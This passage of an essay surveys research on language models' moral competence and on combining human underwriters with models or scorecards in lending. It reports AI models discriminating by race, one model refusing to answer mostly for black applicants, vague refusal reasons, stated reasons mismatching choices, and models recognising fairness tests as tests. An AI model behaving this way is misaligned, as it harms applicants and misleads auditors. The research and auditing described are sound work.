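Some tests rely on ordinary readers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified moral Turing test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, without saying which were which. The readers rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked to identify the computer's texts, they did better than chance, possibly because those texts were better.

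*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, with advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The columnist is a professional philosopher, with more training in ethics than most underwriters have.

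These ratings show that readers like what the models write, but not that the advice is right or that a model would give the same advice if the letter put the same facts in different words. Readers also give credit for good prose itself. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. A refused applicant might rate a gracious letter from a language model above a curt one from an underwriter without having learned why the bank refused her.

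### Performance and competence

In a February 2026 article in Nature, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance from moral competence, a distinction these ratings miss. Performance is only the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, whereas competence depends on why the model produces them.

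The difference matters for predicting what a model will do next. If a model favours the car buyer because it responds to the way illness excuses a missed payment, it should also handle an applicant who fell behind while nursing a parent, but it may not if it has only picked up that the word "illness" tends to precede leniency. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which one would want to know which is the case.

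Haas and her colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is that a model can imitate the form of good reasoning without being guided by it. The second is that many considerations, moral and non-moral, bear on a decision at once. A model that approves the car buyer if she was ill but refuses her if she gambled may be responding to what she deserves, or only to the higher chance that a gambler will default again. The third is that people hold different values, so a model used around the world cannot be marked against a single answer key. Haas and her colleagues recommend combining tests that try to make a model fail with tests that try to confirm its ability.

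Existing tests are also too easy in one respect. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. A loan file doesn't highlight them, so someone has to notice, for example, that the car buyer's two missed payments fall in the same months as a hospital bill.

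### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, is meant to assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria weighted by importance. The model under test writes an analysis of the dilemma, and another model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion.

For example, a much shorter rubric for the car buyer's case could award 3 points for mentioning that illness was not her fault, 3 for considering what default would do to her, 2 for considering customers who paid while ill, and 2 for recommending that the bank ask for a doctor's letter. A model that covers everything except the letter would score 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.

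Leading models did not do especially well on the real rubrics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports scores of 68 to 72 per cent for three of them on a sample of 100 cases. But Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written lists of considerations while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. So they had the models write their own rubrics, as the philosophers had, and the automated judge checked how much of the philosophers' rubric each one contained.

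| Model | Essay, marked by the philosophers' rubric | Philosophers' criteria found in the model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' criteria also included points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 cases that seemed to have the most considerations found only in the philosophers' rubrics. Even in these cases, across 11 models, they counted 5,748 criteria unique to the model and 2,542 unique to the philosophers. However, many of the models' extra criteria concerned how to argue well, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers more often named particular consequences, including effects on someone's career or finances, which a lender would need to notice.

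They also complain about the philosophers' wording of the criteria. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 looked for criteria that broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The two models changed 44 per cent of 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. In the car buyer's rubric, "recommends asking for a doctor's letter" might become "suggests a way to check her account". An answer that proposed phoning her employer would then earn the 2 points.

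This correction is fair if the old wording was arbitrary, but a looser marking scheme will raise any model's marks, and here language models decided what to loosen. The revised test also barely separates weak models from strong ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 89.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The table has a similarly odd result, with Mistral 7B, a small and rather old model, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. It seems more likely that these measures reward covering many points than that such models reason about ethics as well as the best ones.

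Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no philosopher sat the essay test, so nobody knows whether a person would score higher or lower than 70 per cent. They also acknowledge that the rubrics cannot check whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis.

Even small language models list most of the considerations a philosopher lists, so nobody can reasonably defend human underwriters by arguing that a model has no information about which considerations bear on a case. However, listing considerations is much easier than weighing them.

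### Verdicts that shift with irrelevant details

A competent judge should give the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and several small open models do this. They took their method from psychology, where experiments suggest that lawnmower noise makes people less helpful. They preceded moral questions with short emotional passages or pictures that had no bearing on the case, such as a description of a foul smell.

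In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 percentage points. Emotion accounted for only part of this drop, because neutral passages also lowered the probability. Across the models, unpleasant passages did at most 9 points worse than neutral ones. Emotion made a much bigger difference when models judged other people's conduct. With Gemma 3 4B, unpleasant passages raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" by 48 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 showed consistently smaller effects, so the problem might be limited to small models.

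Later tests of larger models are less reassuring. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three workplace dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. They worded each dilemma five ways without changing the facts, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4's largest shift was 97 points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one comparison.

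In one of the dilemmas, a customer asks a financial service's assistant what the service does with personal data. The assistant has instructions to be helpful, but also to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly. The researchers scored each model's decisiveness from 0 (choosing as if by coin toss) to 1 (making the same choice every time). Six of the nine models scored below 0.2. A bank that used one of these six would arbitrarily treat identical customers differently.

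Yet the same models did respond to relevant facts. In another dilemma, an assistant could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half her monthly pension. GPT-5.4 was erratic in the data dilemma but chose correctly every time once further facts made one option clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem of being too rigid. It almost always disclosed the information, and still insisted on disclosure after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors.

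Three scripted dilemmas are a small sample, and the researchers did not test people on them. A lender can also reduce the problem by putting every application into one fixed form, so that the question never changes, but applicants' own words will still vary. If the car buyer explains her illness in a letter, her phrasing may affect the result, and O'Neil's objection to scoring people on their spelling would apply again.

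### Stated reasons and actual choices

A bank that relies on a model's explanation needs the explanation to match the decision. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Other models then graded the responses on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with roughly 20 per cent among human adults. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models the language of mature moral thought without the substance, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

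Most models' stated reasons broadly matched their choices. The association was 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons at a higher moral stage than the graders assigned to their choices. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning.

This is weaker evidence of empty rhetoric than it first seems. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons and held that either choice could be defended at any stage, so assigning a stage to the choice itself is awkward. A moral philosopher would also talk mostly about principles, and we wouldn't call that ventriloquism. The dilemmas were also famous ones, including the trolley problem, and the models' training data probably included many discussions of them. A better test would compare a model's statements about fairness with its decisions in a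 task that isn't presented as being about fairness.

### Language models as underwriters

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. Its reply included "I rely on objective criteria and general principles of finance". The researchers then gave the model mortgage applications to assess.

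The test used 1,000 real American loan applications from 2022. Each application appeared in six versions, which combined three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) with two labels for the applicant's race, black and white. The income, debts, property value and loan amount stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate for each of the 6,000 versions.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to have the same effect. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for black applicants. Both gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores.

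Higher risk does not explain the extra interest. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans with known outcomes, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in missed payments between black and white borrowers. Without information on race, the model recommended rates that showed no significant racial gap after allowing for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. When given the borrower's race, it recommended rates about 0.43 percentage points higher for black borrowers.

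The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the leading ones available in April 2024. All eight recommended higher rates for black applicants. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74 per cent of black applicants, but for nearly all white ones. It often declined on the ground that lenders should not consider race. The principle was fine, but the model was itself treating people differently by race, because it objected almost only when the applicant was black.

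Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, and Bowen and colleagues do not expect them to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for underwriting. Subtler signals of race had smaller effects. Distinctively black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 percentage points and raised its interest rates by 0.1 percentage points.

When the researchers added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest gap. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently make much fairer recommendations than it did by default. One interpretation is that the model had learned what fairness requires but did not apply it, a fault that critics might also find in human underwriters.

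Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, think such instructions may mask a bias that remains inside the model. They found racial gaps in five open models from around July 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Anyone can inspect and alter an open model's internal workings, so they adjusted the models' representation of race directly. This reduced the gaps by a third on average and by up to 70 per cent, without harming general performance.

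Instructions also proved unreliable in a more recent test. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and left out the applicant's race. They gave each application to a model twice, once with details of its actual neighbourhood, which had many minority residents, and once with details of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was for largely Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent of the white-neighbourhood versions.

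Telling the models to disregard neighbourhood demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly widened Qwen2.5 7B's. Giving the models the role of a fair lending examiner made both Llama models worse.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so an ordinary audit would have passed it. But it gave more reasons, and vaguer ones, when it refused people from minority neighbourhoods. Among applications refused in both versions, it cited "Other" for 51.3 per cent of those placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State and 7.7 per cent of those placed in white ones. Applicants cannot correct or contest such a reason. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, cited the applicant's credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

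The test may exaggerate what would happen at a bank. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents outright and left out the credit score, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on. They did not test large commercial models.

### Newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested large commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models. They put 40 names signalling race and gender on 12 invented credit files, and did the same for job applications and medical cases. The models rated the files, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 differences between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

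When the same file appeared under four names, the models always ranked the applicants equally, but 89 per cent of the time they described the request in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. Because recognising the test might have explained the equal rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the comparison by mixing files of different quality. The models then mentioned such a test only 2 per cent of the time, and still showed no significant racial gap. They did favour whichever applicant came first in the list, by about a tenth of a place, although list order, like a surname, is irrelevant to a loan.

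Hiring tests show a similar change over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports results for 24,024 pairs of CVs per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured black applicants by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference.

The 8.5-point gap is therefore not a fact about language models in general, but it is too early to say that the problem has gone. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, which had a small effect even on GPT-4 Turbo, and in lending they could not rule out a small penalty in the rankings. They did not repeat the tests with stated race or neighbourhood that had produced the large gaps in other models.

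All these audits also test only one part of moral competence, which is ignoring facts that should not matter, and random decisions would pass them. Bowen and colleagues' models did better than chance on financial facts, since they generally favoured applicants with higher credit scores. But neither their mortgage prompts nor those of Agarwal and colleagues had a place for an applicant to explain a missed payment, so we can't tell from the results how a model would treat the car buyer's illness.

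## The case for combining people and machines, and its conditions

A lender might decide better with both an underwriter and a credit score than with either alone, because the underwriter can phone the car buyer and ask about her missed payments, which a score can't do. Psychologists have argued over a version of this claim since the 1940s, mostly about patients, students and prisoners, and their evidence supports it less than one might expect.

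### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert's judgement or a formula better predicts people's behaviour. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the experts had not clearly outperformed the formulas in any of them.

Some of the formulas were very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job. He then counted how many were in each man's favour, in effect using a scorecard that gave one point for each favourable fact. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, whereas 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

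Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported on 136 studies comparing the predictions of formulas with those of experts, including doctors, parole boards and admissions committees. The formula was substantially more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were substantially more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as substantial if it was at least as large as the gap between being right 60 per cent and 50 per cent of the time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts with more training or experience did hardly any better against the formula than other experts.

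In most of the studies the experts also had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, university counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test and the students' school marks. The counsellors also had personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview, yet they predicted women's grades no better than the formula did, and men's grades worse. Lenders who expect a conversation to reveal what a score misses have reason to doubt this. But these studies compared only the accuracy of predictions, so they don't show whether an expert or a formula would treat the car buyer more fairly.

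Recht argues that the way we compare formulas with people almost guarantees that the formulas will win. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 88 of them will repay. Someone who has only the files can do no better than predict repayment for all 100, and will be right 88 times. An underwriter who picks out 12 likely defaulters on a hunch will be right about 79 times on average. This reasoning applies when the facts are in a form a computer can read, there are only a few possible outcomes, the future resembles the past, and we judge both people and formulas by their average success. Under those conditions, a person needs information from outside the file to beat a good formula.

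The supply of such information may be shrinking. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, which formulas could not use in 1954. A letter about the car buyer's illness is soft information to a bank with an ordinary scorecard, but the bank could have a language model read it if it trusted the model not to be swayed by her wording.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example in favour of human judgement. A formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Then someone learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would disregard the formula's prediction, although no researcher would have thought to include hip casts in the formula. Each fact of this kind is rare, but there are many such facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

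The broken leg and the record of the formulas together give an argument for combination:

1. A formula usually weighs the facts it contains at least as well as an expert does.
2. Some cases turn on a fact that the formula lacks.
3. A person can sometimes discover that fact and work out what follows from it.
4. So a lender should rely on the formula but let a person depart from it in those cases.

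The conclusion also assumes that people can tell which exceptions justify overruling the formula. Grove and Meehl doubted this. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would have been more accurate overall, and they very rarely were. A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception to judge, because a hip cast is unmistakable and everybody knows it prevents a trip to the cinema. An underwriter who hears that the car buyer was ill has to judge whether this is true, whether she has recovered, and how well a past illness predicts future payments.

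Grove and Meehl's argument is weaker against experts who override a formula than against experts who work alone. An expert who predicts every case from scratch will often disagree with the formula just because they weigh ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that these disagreements could hide a smaller number of sound ones based on special facts. They suggest that experts should learn to overrule the formula only occasionally, when the special fact is clear-cut, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

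They had less patience with people who said that the methods complement each other and claimed to use both. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. A lender that wants to combine an underwriter's judgement with a score likewise has to decide which prevails when they differ.

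### What a combination can gain

Complementarity means that a person and a machine decide better together than either does alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace it to two kinds of difference between the person and the machine. They may have different information, as when only the underwriter has spoken to the applicant, or they may differ in what they can do with the same information.

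Their example has 25 cases. The machine alone gets 12 right and the person alone gets 10, but they mostly succeed on different cases, and both get only five wrong. A team that always picked the correct answer when either had it would therefore get 20 right. The actual team gets 16. It adopts the person's correct answer in three of the eight cases where only the person was right, solves three of the five cases that both got wrong by combining information from each, and gets two cases wrong that the machine had right.

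Adding a person to a model doesn't help if both make the same mistakes. Even if they make different ones, the team has to work out which to trust in each case, and overall success rates don't show that. In one of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, people estimated house prices with advice from a model, and only the people could see a photograph of the house. The pairs did better than either alone. More often, though, as Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge, adding a person to a strong model has produced a team that beats the person but not the model.

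### When overrides help

Whether overrides make a lender's decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors, overturns only 5 per cent of correct decisions, and reviews 1,000 cases decided by more and less accurate machines.

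| Machine's errors | Errors fixed | New errors made | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 50 | 20 | about 47 | about 77 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row but helps only in the top one. With these figures, review makes decisions worse overall once the machine's error rate falls below about 11 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the reviewer could overturn no more than about 2 per cent of correct decisions and still break even. So if a bank buys a better model but keeps its old review process, a process that used to improve decisions may now make them worse than the model's own.

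Errors in lending also have very unequal costs, so counting them can be misleading. The car buyer's bank gains 100 on a loan repaid and loses 900 on a default. Suppose it has refused many applicants with a 12 per cent risk of default, and an underwriter approves 50 of them. If the underwriter chooses no better than chance, 44 will repay and six will default, and the bank will lose 5,400 − 4,400 = 1,000. If the underwriter has used telephone calls to pick out people whose real risk is 6 per cent, 47 will repay and three will default, and the bank will gain 4,700 − 2,700 = 2,000. Most of the loans are repaid in both cases, so an underwriter could remember dozens of successful overrides and still be losing the bank money.

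When some errors cost more than others, the total the lender saves from the errors a reviewer catches must exceed the total it loses from the correct decisions the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who stops a few defaults may therefore be worth having even if they turn away more good borrowers. If the lender also counts the harm to borrowers, the same reviewer might no longer be worth having.

None of this arithmetic can show whether a moral exception was right. If the underwriter approves the car buyer out of fairness, and not because her risk is lower than it looks, her repayment record won't show whether the exception was worth making. The bank still needs to know how often underwriters make exceptions for people who deserve them and how often for people who merely plead well. To find out, it has to decide who deserves an exception, and it can't get that from repayment records.

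### How review goes wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should not, lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. In the extreme case the reviewer agrees with everything. The decisions are then as accurate as the machine's alone, but the lender pays the reviewer for nothing, and applicants and managers believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist. Explanations don't necessarily help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people accepted a model's recommendations more often when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

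Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation when one should follow it, raises the share of correct decisions that a reviewer overturns. For example, an underwriter who has seen a high-scoring borrower default may distrust the next ten high scores, although some borrowers will default even when a good model gives them high scores.

It is hard to reduce one of these problems without increasing the other. Suppose a bank tells its reviewers to be more sceptical, and they now catch 60 per cent of errors instead of 40, but overturn 10 per cent of correct decisions instead of 5. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers used to fix 40 errors and make 45, a net increase of five. They now fix 60 and make 90, a net increase of 30. Reviewers need to get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and Hemmer and colleagues point out that people often misjudge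 their own ability compared with the machine's.

Recht adds the erosion of expertise and decision fatigue. Underwriters presumably learn what an ordinary file looks like by deciding many of them and seeing how the loans turn out. If a machine takes over that work, experienced underwriters will get less practice and new ones may never acquire the skill, though the bank still relies on them to notice when the machine is wrong. Reviewers are also likely to pay less attention. When a machine errs in one case out of 20, a reviewer reads 19 correct decisions for each mistake and naturally comes to expect no mistakes. The table above assumed that the reviewer still catches 40 per cent of errors as the machine improves. If attention declines as errors become rarer, the bottom row overstates how many the reviewer catches.

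### Ways of dividing the work

A lender can combine people and machines in several ways, and they ask very different things of the people.

The simplest arrangement is for people to set the aims and limits and for the machine to apply them to every application. Nobody has to stay alert while reviewing many files, and people can put all their moral effort into choices such as the cut-off and which facts to use. But managers have to think of the hard cases in advance, and broken-leg cases are by nature the ones nobody thought of.

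People can still contribute their impressions under this design because, as Grove and Meehl point out, an expert's rating can be one of the facts in a formula. In 1941 a researcher combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions, into a scale for predicting the results of electroshock treatment. The scale was correct for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, whereas the psychiatrists' own predictions were correct for 52 per cent. An underwriter could likewise ring the car buyer and rate her explanation from 1 to 5. Past results would determine how much weight, if any, the model gave that rating.

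When the machine advises and a person decides, the person has to judge every recommendation, and the override condition applies to every case. This is the most demanding arrangement, and the one people usually picture when they call for a human in the loop.

A lender can instead let the machine decide the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to a person, as banks do with their gray zones. Suppose the machine refers 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer as before, who catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct decisions, would fix 24 errors and introduce seven, a net reduction of 17. Reviewing the other 800 cases as well would fix 16 more errors but introduce 38, leaving five more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything. This assumes that the reviewer is as good with difficult cases as with easy ones, which is doubtful.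 The reviewer also never sees a mistake in a case that the machine treats as clear, perhaps because a credit report contains somebody else's bankruptcy.

Review on appeal could catch that mistake, because applicants choose which cases a person sees. Someone with a broken leg knows about it, and the car buyer knows why she missed her payments. The reviewer listens to new facts and checks them, which is closer to what people do well than scanning files for errors. But people appeal only against refusals, so appeals will not protect anyone from a loan that was bad for them. The people with the best grounds for an appeal may also not know how to make one.

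Finally, an expert can add rules to a learned model. Researchers tried this with a model trained on 500 Lending Club loans from 2016. They counted a profit of $300 for each loan repaid and a loss of $1,000 for each default, and chose the most profitable cut-off. The model misjudged 195 of the 500 loans. To save the expert time, they selected the 24 errors that a second model, trained on 5,000 loans, had not made. For each case, the expert looked for something the model had missed, such as how comfortably the applicant's income covered the debts, and turned it into a rule. The expert then added conditions one at a time until the rule no longer changed any decision the model had got right. The expert could not make sense of four cases and dealt with the other 20 using eleven rules, which took about four minutes each.

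The researchers then tested the model on 10,000 loans from 2018. With the rules, it approved 9.1 per cent more good loans and 8.7 per cent more bad ones, and profit rose by 10.3 per cent. Training it on the larger set without the rules raised profit by 21.5 per cent, and adding the rules to that model raised it by a further 3.9 per cent. So about an hour of an expert's work raised profit nearly half as much as adding 4,500 loans to the training set.

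The rules mainly led the lender to approve more applicants. This usually means accepting riskier people, so the expert did well to keep the mix of good and bad loans about the same, but the researchers did not compare the rules with a looser cut-off that approved as many applicants. The expert also knew from the larger model where to look, and a real lender with only 500 loans would not have that help. The data did not identify protected groups, so the experiment could not test whether the rules were fair. In principle, this design suits moral exceptions rather well. A rule about missed payments during an illness would cover every applicant who had been ill, including those who never meet a sympathetic underwriter, and colleagues could debate the rule before anyone used it.

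### Warning the reviewer or withholding the prediction

If a lender wants people to concentrate on uncertain cases, it also has to choose what to show them. Under "selective abstention", the machine withholds uncertain predictions and a person decides those cases unaided. Under "selective friction", the person sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues compare the legal implications of the two approaches, using a hypothetical model that labels loan applicants as low or high risk.

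They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a default probability *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

It is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100 per cent and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50 per cent. A lender that set the threshold at 0.9 would flag applicants with default probabilities between about 32 and 68 per cent.

This works if the dividing line between the two labels is 50 per cent, as in their model, but it would work badly at the car buyer's bank. Her 12 per cent has an entropy of only 0.53, so she would not be flagged, although she is just above the bank's cut-off and a phone call could change the decision. The bank would do better to flag people near its cut-off. It would also want to know whether the 12 per cent came from thousands of similar borrowers or from a handful. Entropy is the same in both cases, but with a handful, the uncertainty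 is partly due to a lack of information, and a person may be able to get more.

Under the flag system, an uncertain application can end in four ways.

| Model's uncertain prediction | Reviewer | Result | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Refused | The reviewer ignored the flag and passed on the model's bias |
| Low risk | Disagrees | Refused | Prejudice, or needless distrust of the model, cost the applicant a loan |
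| Low risk | Agrees | Approved | The borrower may default later, which harms both sides |
| High risk | Disagrees | Approved | The reviewer may rescue the wrong people |

Sargeant and colleagues find the second row the most troubling, because the applicant would have got the loan if nobody had intervened. The last row is the outcome people hope human review will produce, especially for applicants from groups the model has little data on, since an underwriter may know something that the data do not contain. Sargeant and colleagues do not expect reviewers to do this reliably. A reviewer cannot predict the future any better than the model can, and the flag shows only that the model's prediction is uncertain, not in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

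Their objection to abstention is that it may amount to indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. It runs as follows:

1. The rule that sends uncertain cases to an unaided person is the same for everyone.
2. Lenders often have thinner or less accurate records on people from under-represented groups, so the rule catches more of them.
3. Those people wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they happen to get.
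4. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.
5. Reducing wrong refusals is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that unaided officers really do make fewer mistakes in these cases, and that gentler measures, such as recalibrating the model or flagging its predictions, would not be enough.

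Flags avoid part of this problem because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the information in the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider flags legally safer, but leave open whether they lead to better decisions. Flags could be unlawful too if they prompted reviewers to refuse more people from protected groups.

The third step is the most open to dispute because it treats a decision by a loan officer as a disadvantage, whereas many applicants would welcome one. For someone with a thin credit file who would otherwise be refused automatically, a conversation with a loan officer may be well worth a few days' delay and the officer's unpredictability. That depends on whether officers correct more mistakes than they make among the applicants the rule sends them. A lender would have to check this separately for each group, since officers who do well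 on average may still do badly with the people they understand least.

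## Experiments with people who judge applicants with a machine's advice

In an experiment, researchers usually know the right answer to every case, so they can count both the mistakes people correct and the ones they introduce. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than either people or the machine alone, whichever was better.

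The gaps are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which puts different measures of success on one scale. People and machines together did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, a small one. That small gap is an average of opposite results. When the machine was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with using the machine alone, but when people were better, adding the machine raised performance by 0.46.

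In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people received advice from a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with advice, which was worse than the machine alone. At identifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice, which was better than either people or the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it.

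Lending looks more like the hotel reviews, because formulas usually predict at least as well as experts who have the same file. It is also set up like most of these experiments. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Adding explanations or the machine's confidence level made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between people and machines in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

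The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and the loss might have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But a later synthesis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a loss again. Combinations of people and machines beat people alone by 0.53 but, in the 171 comparisons that allowed the test, fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and machines divided the work. An interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) similarly advises lenders to let the algorithm anchor routine decisions and have people act within clearly defined protocols.

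For the later synthesis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, a category that would include most scorecards. Their results therefore apply more to underwriters who use a chatbot than to those who use a credit score.

### Loan specialists and detailed scores

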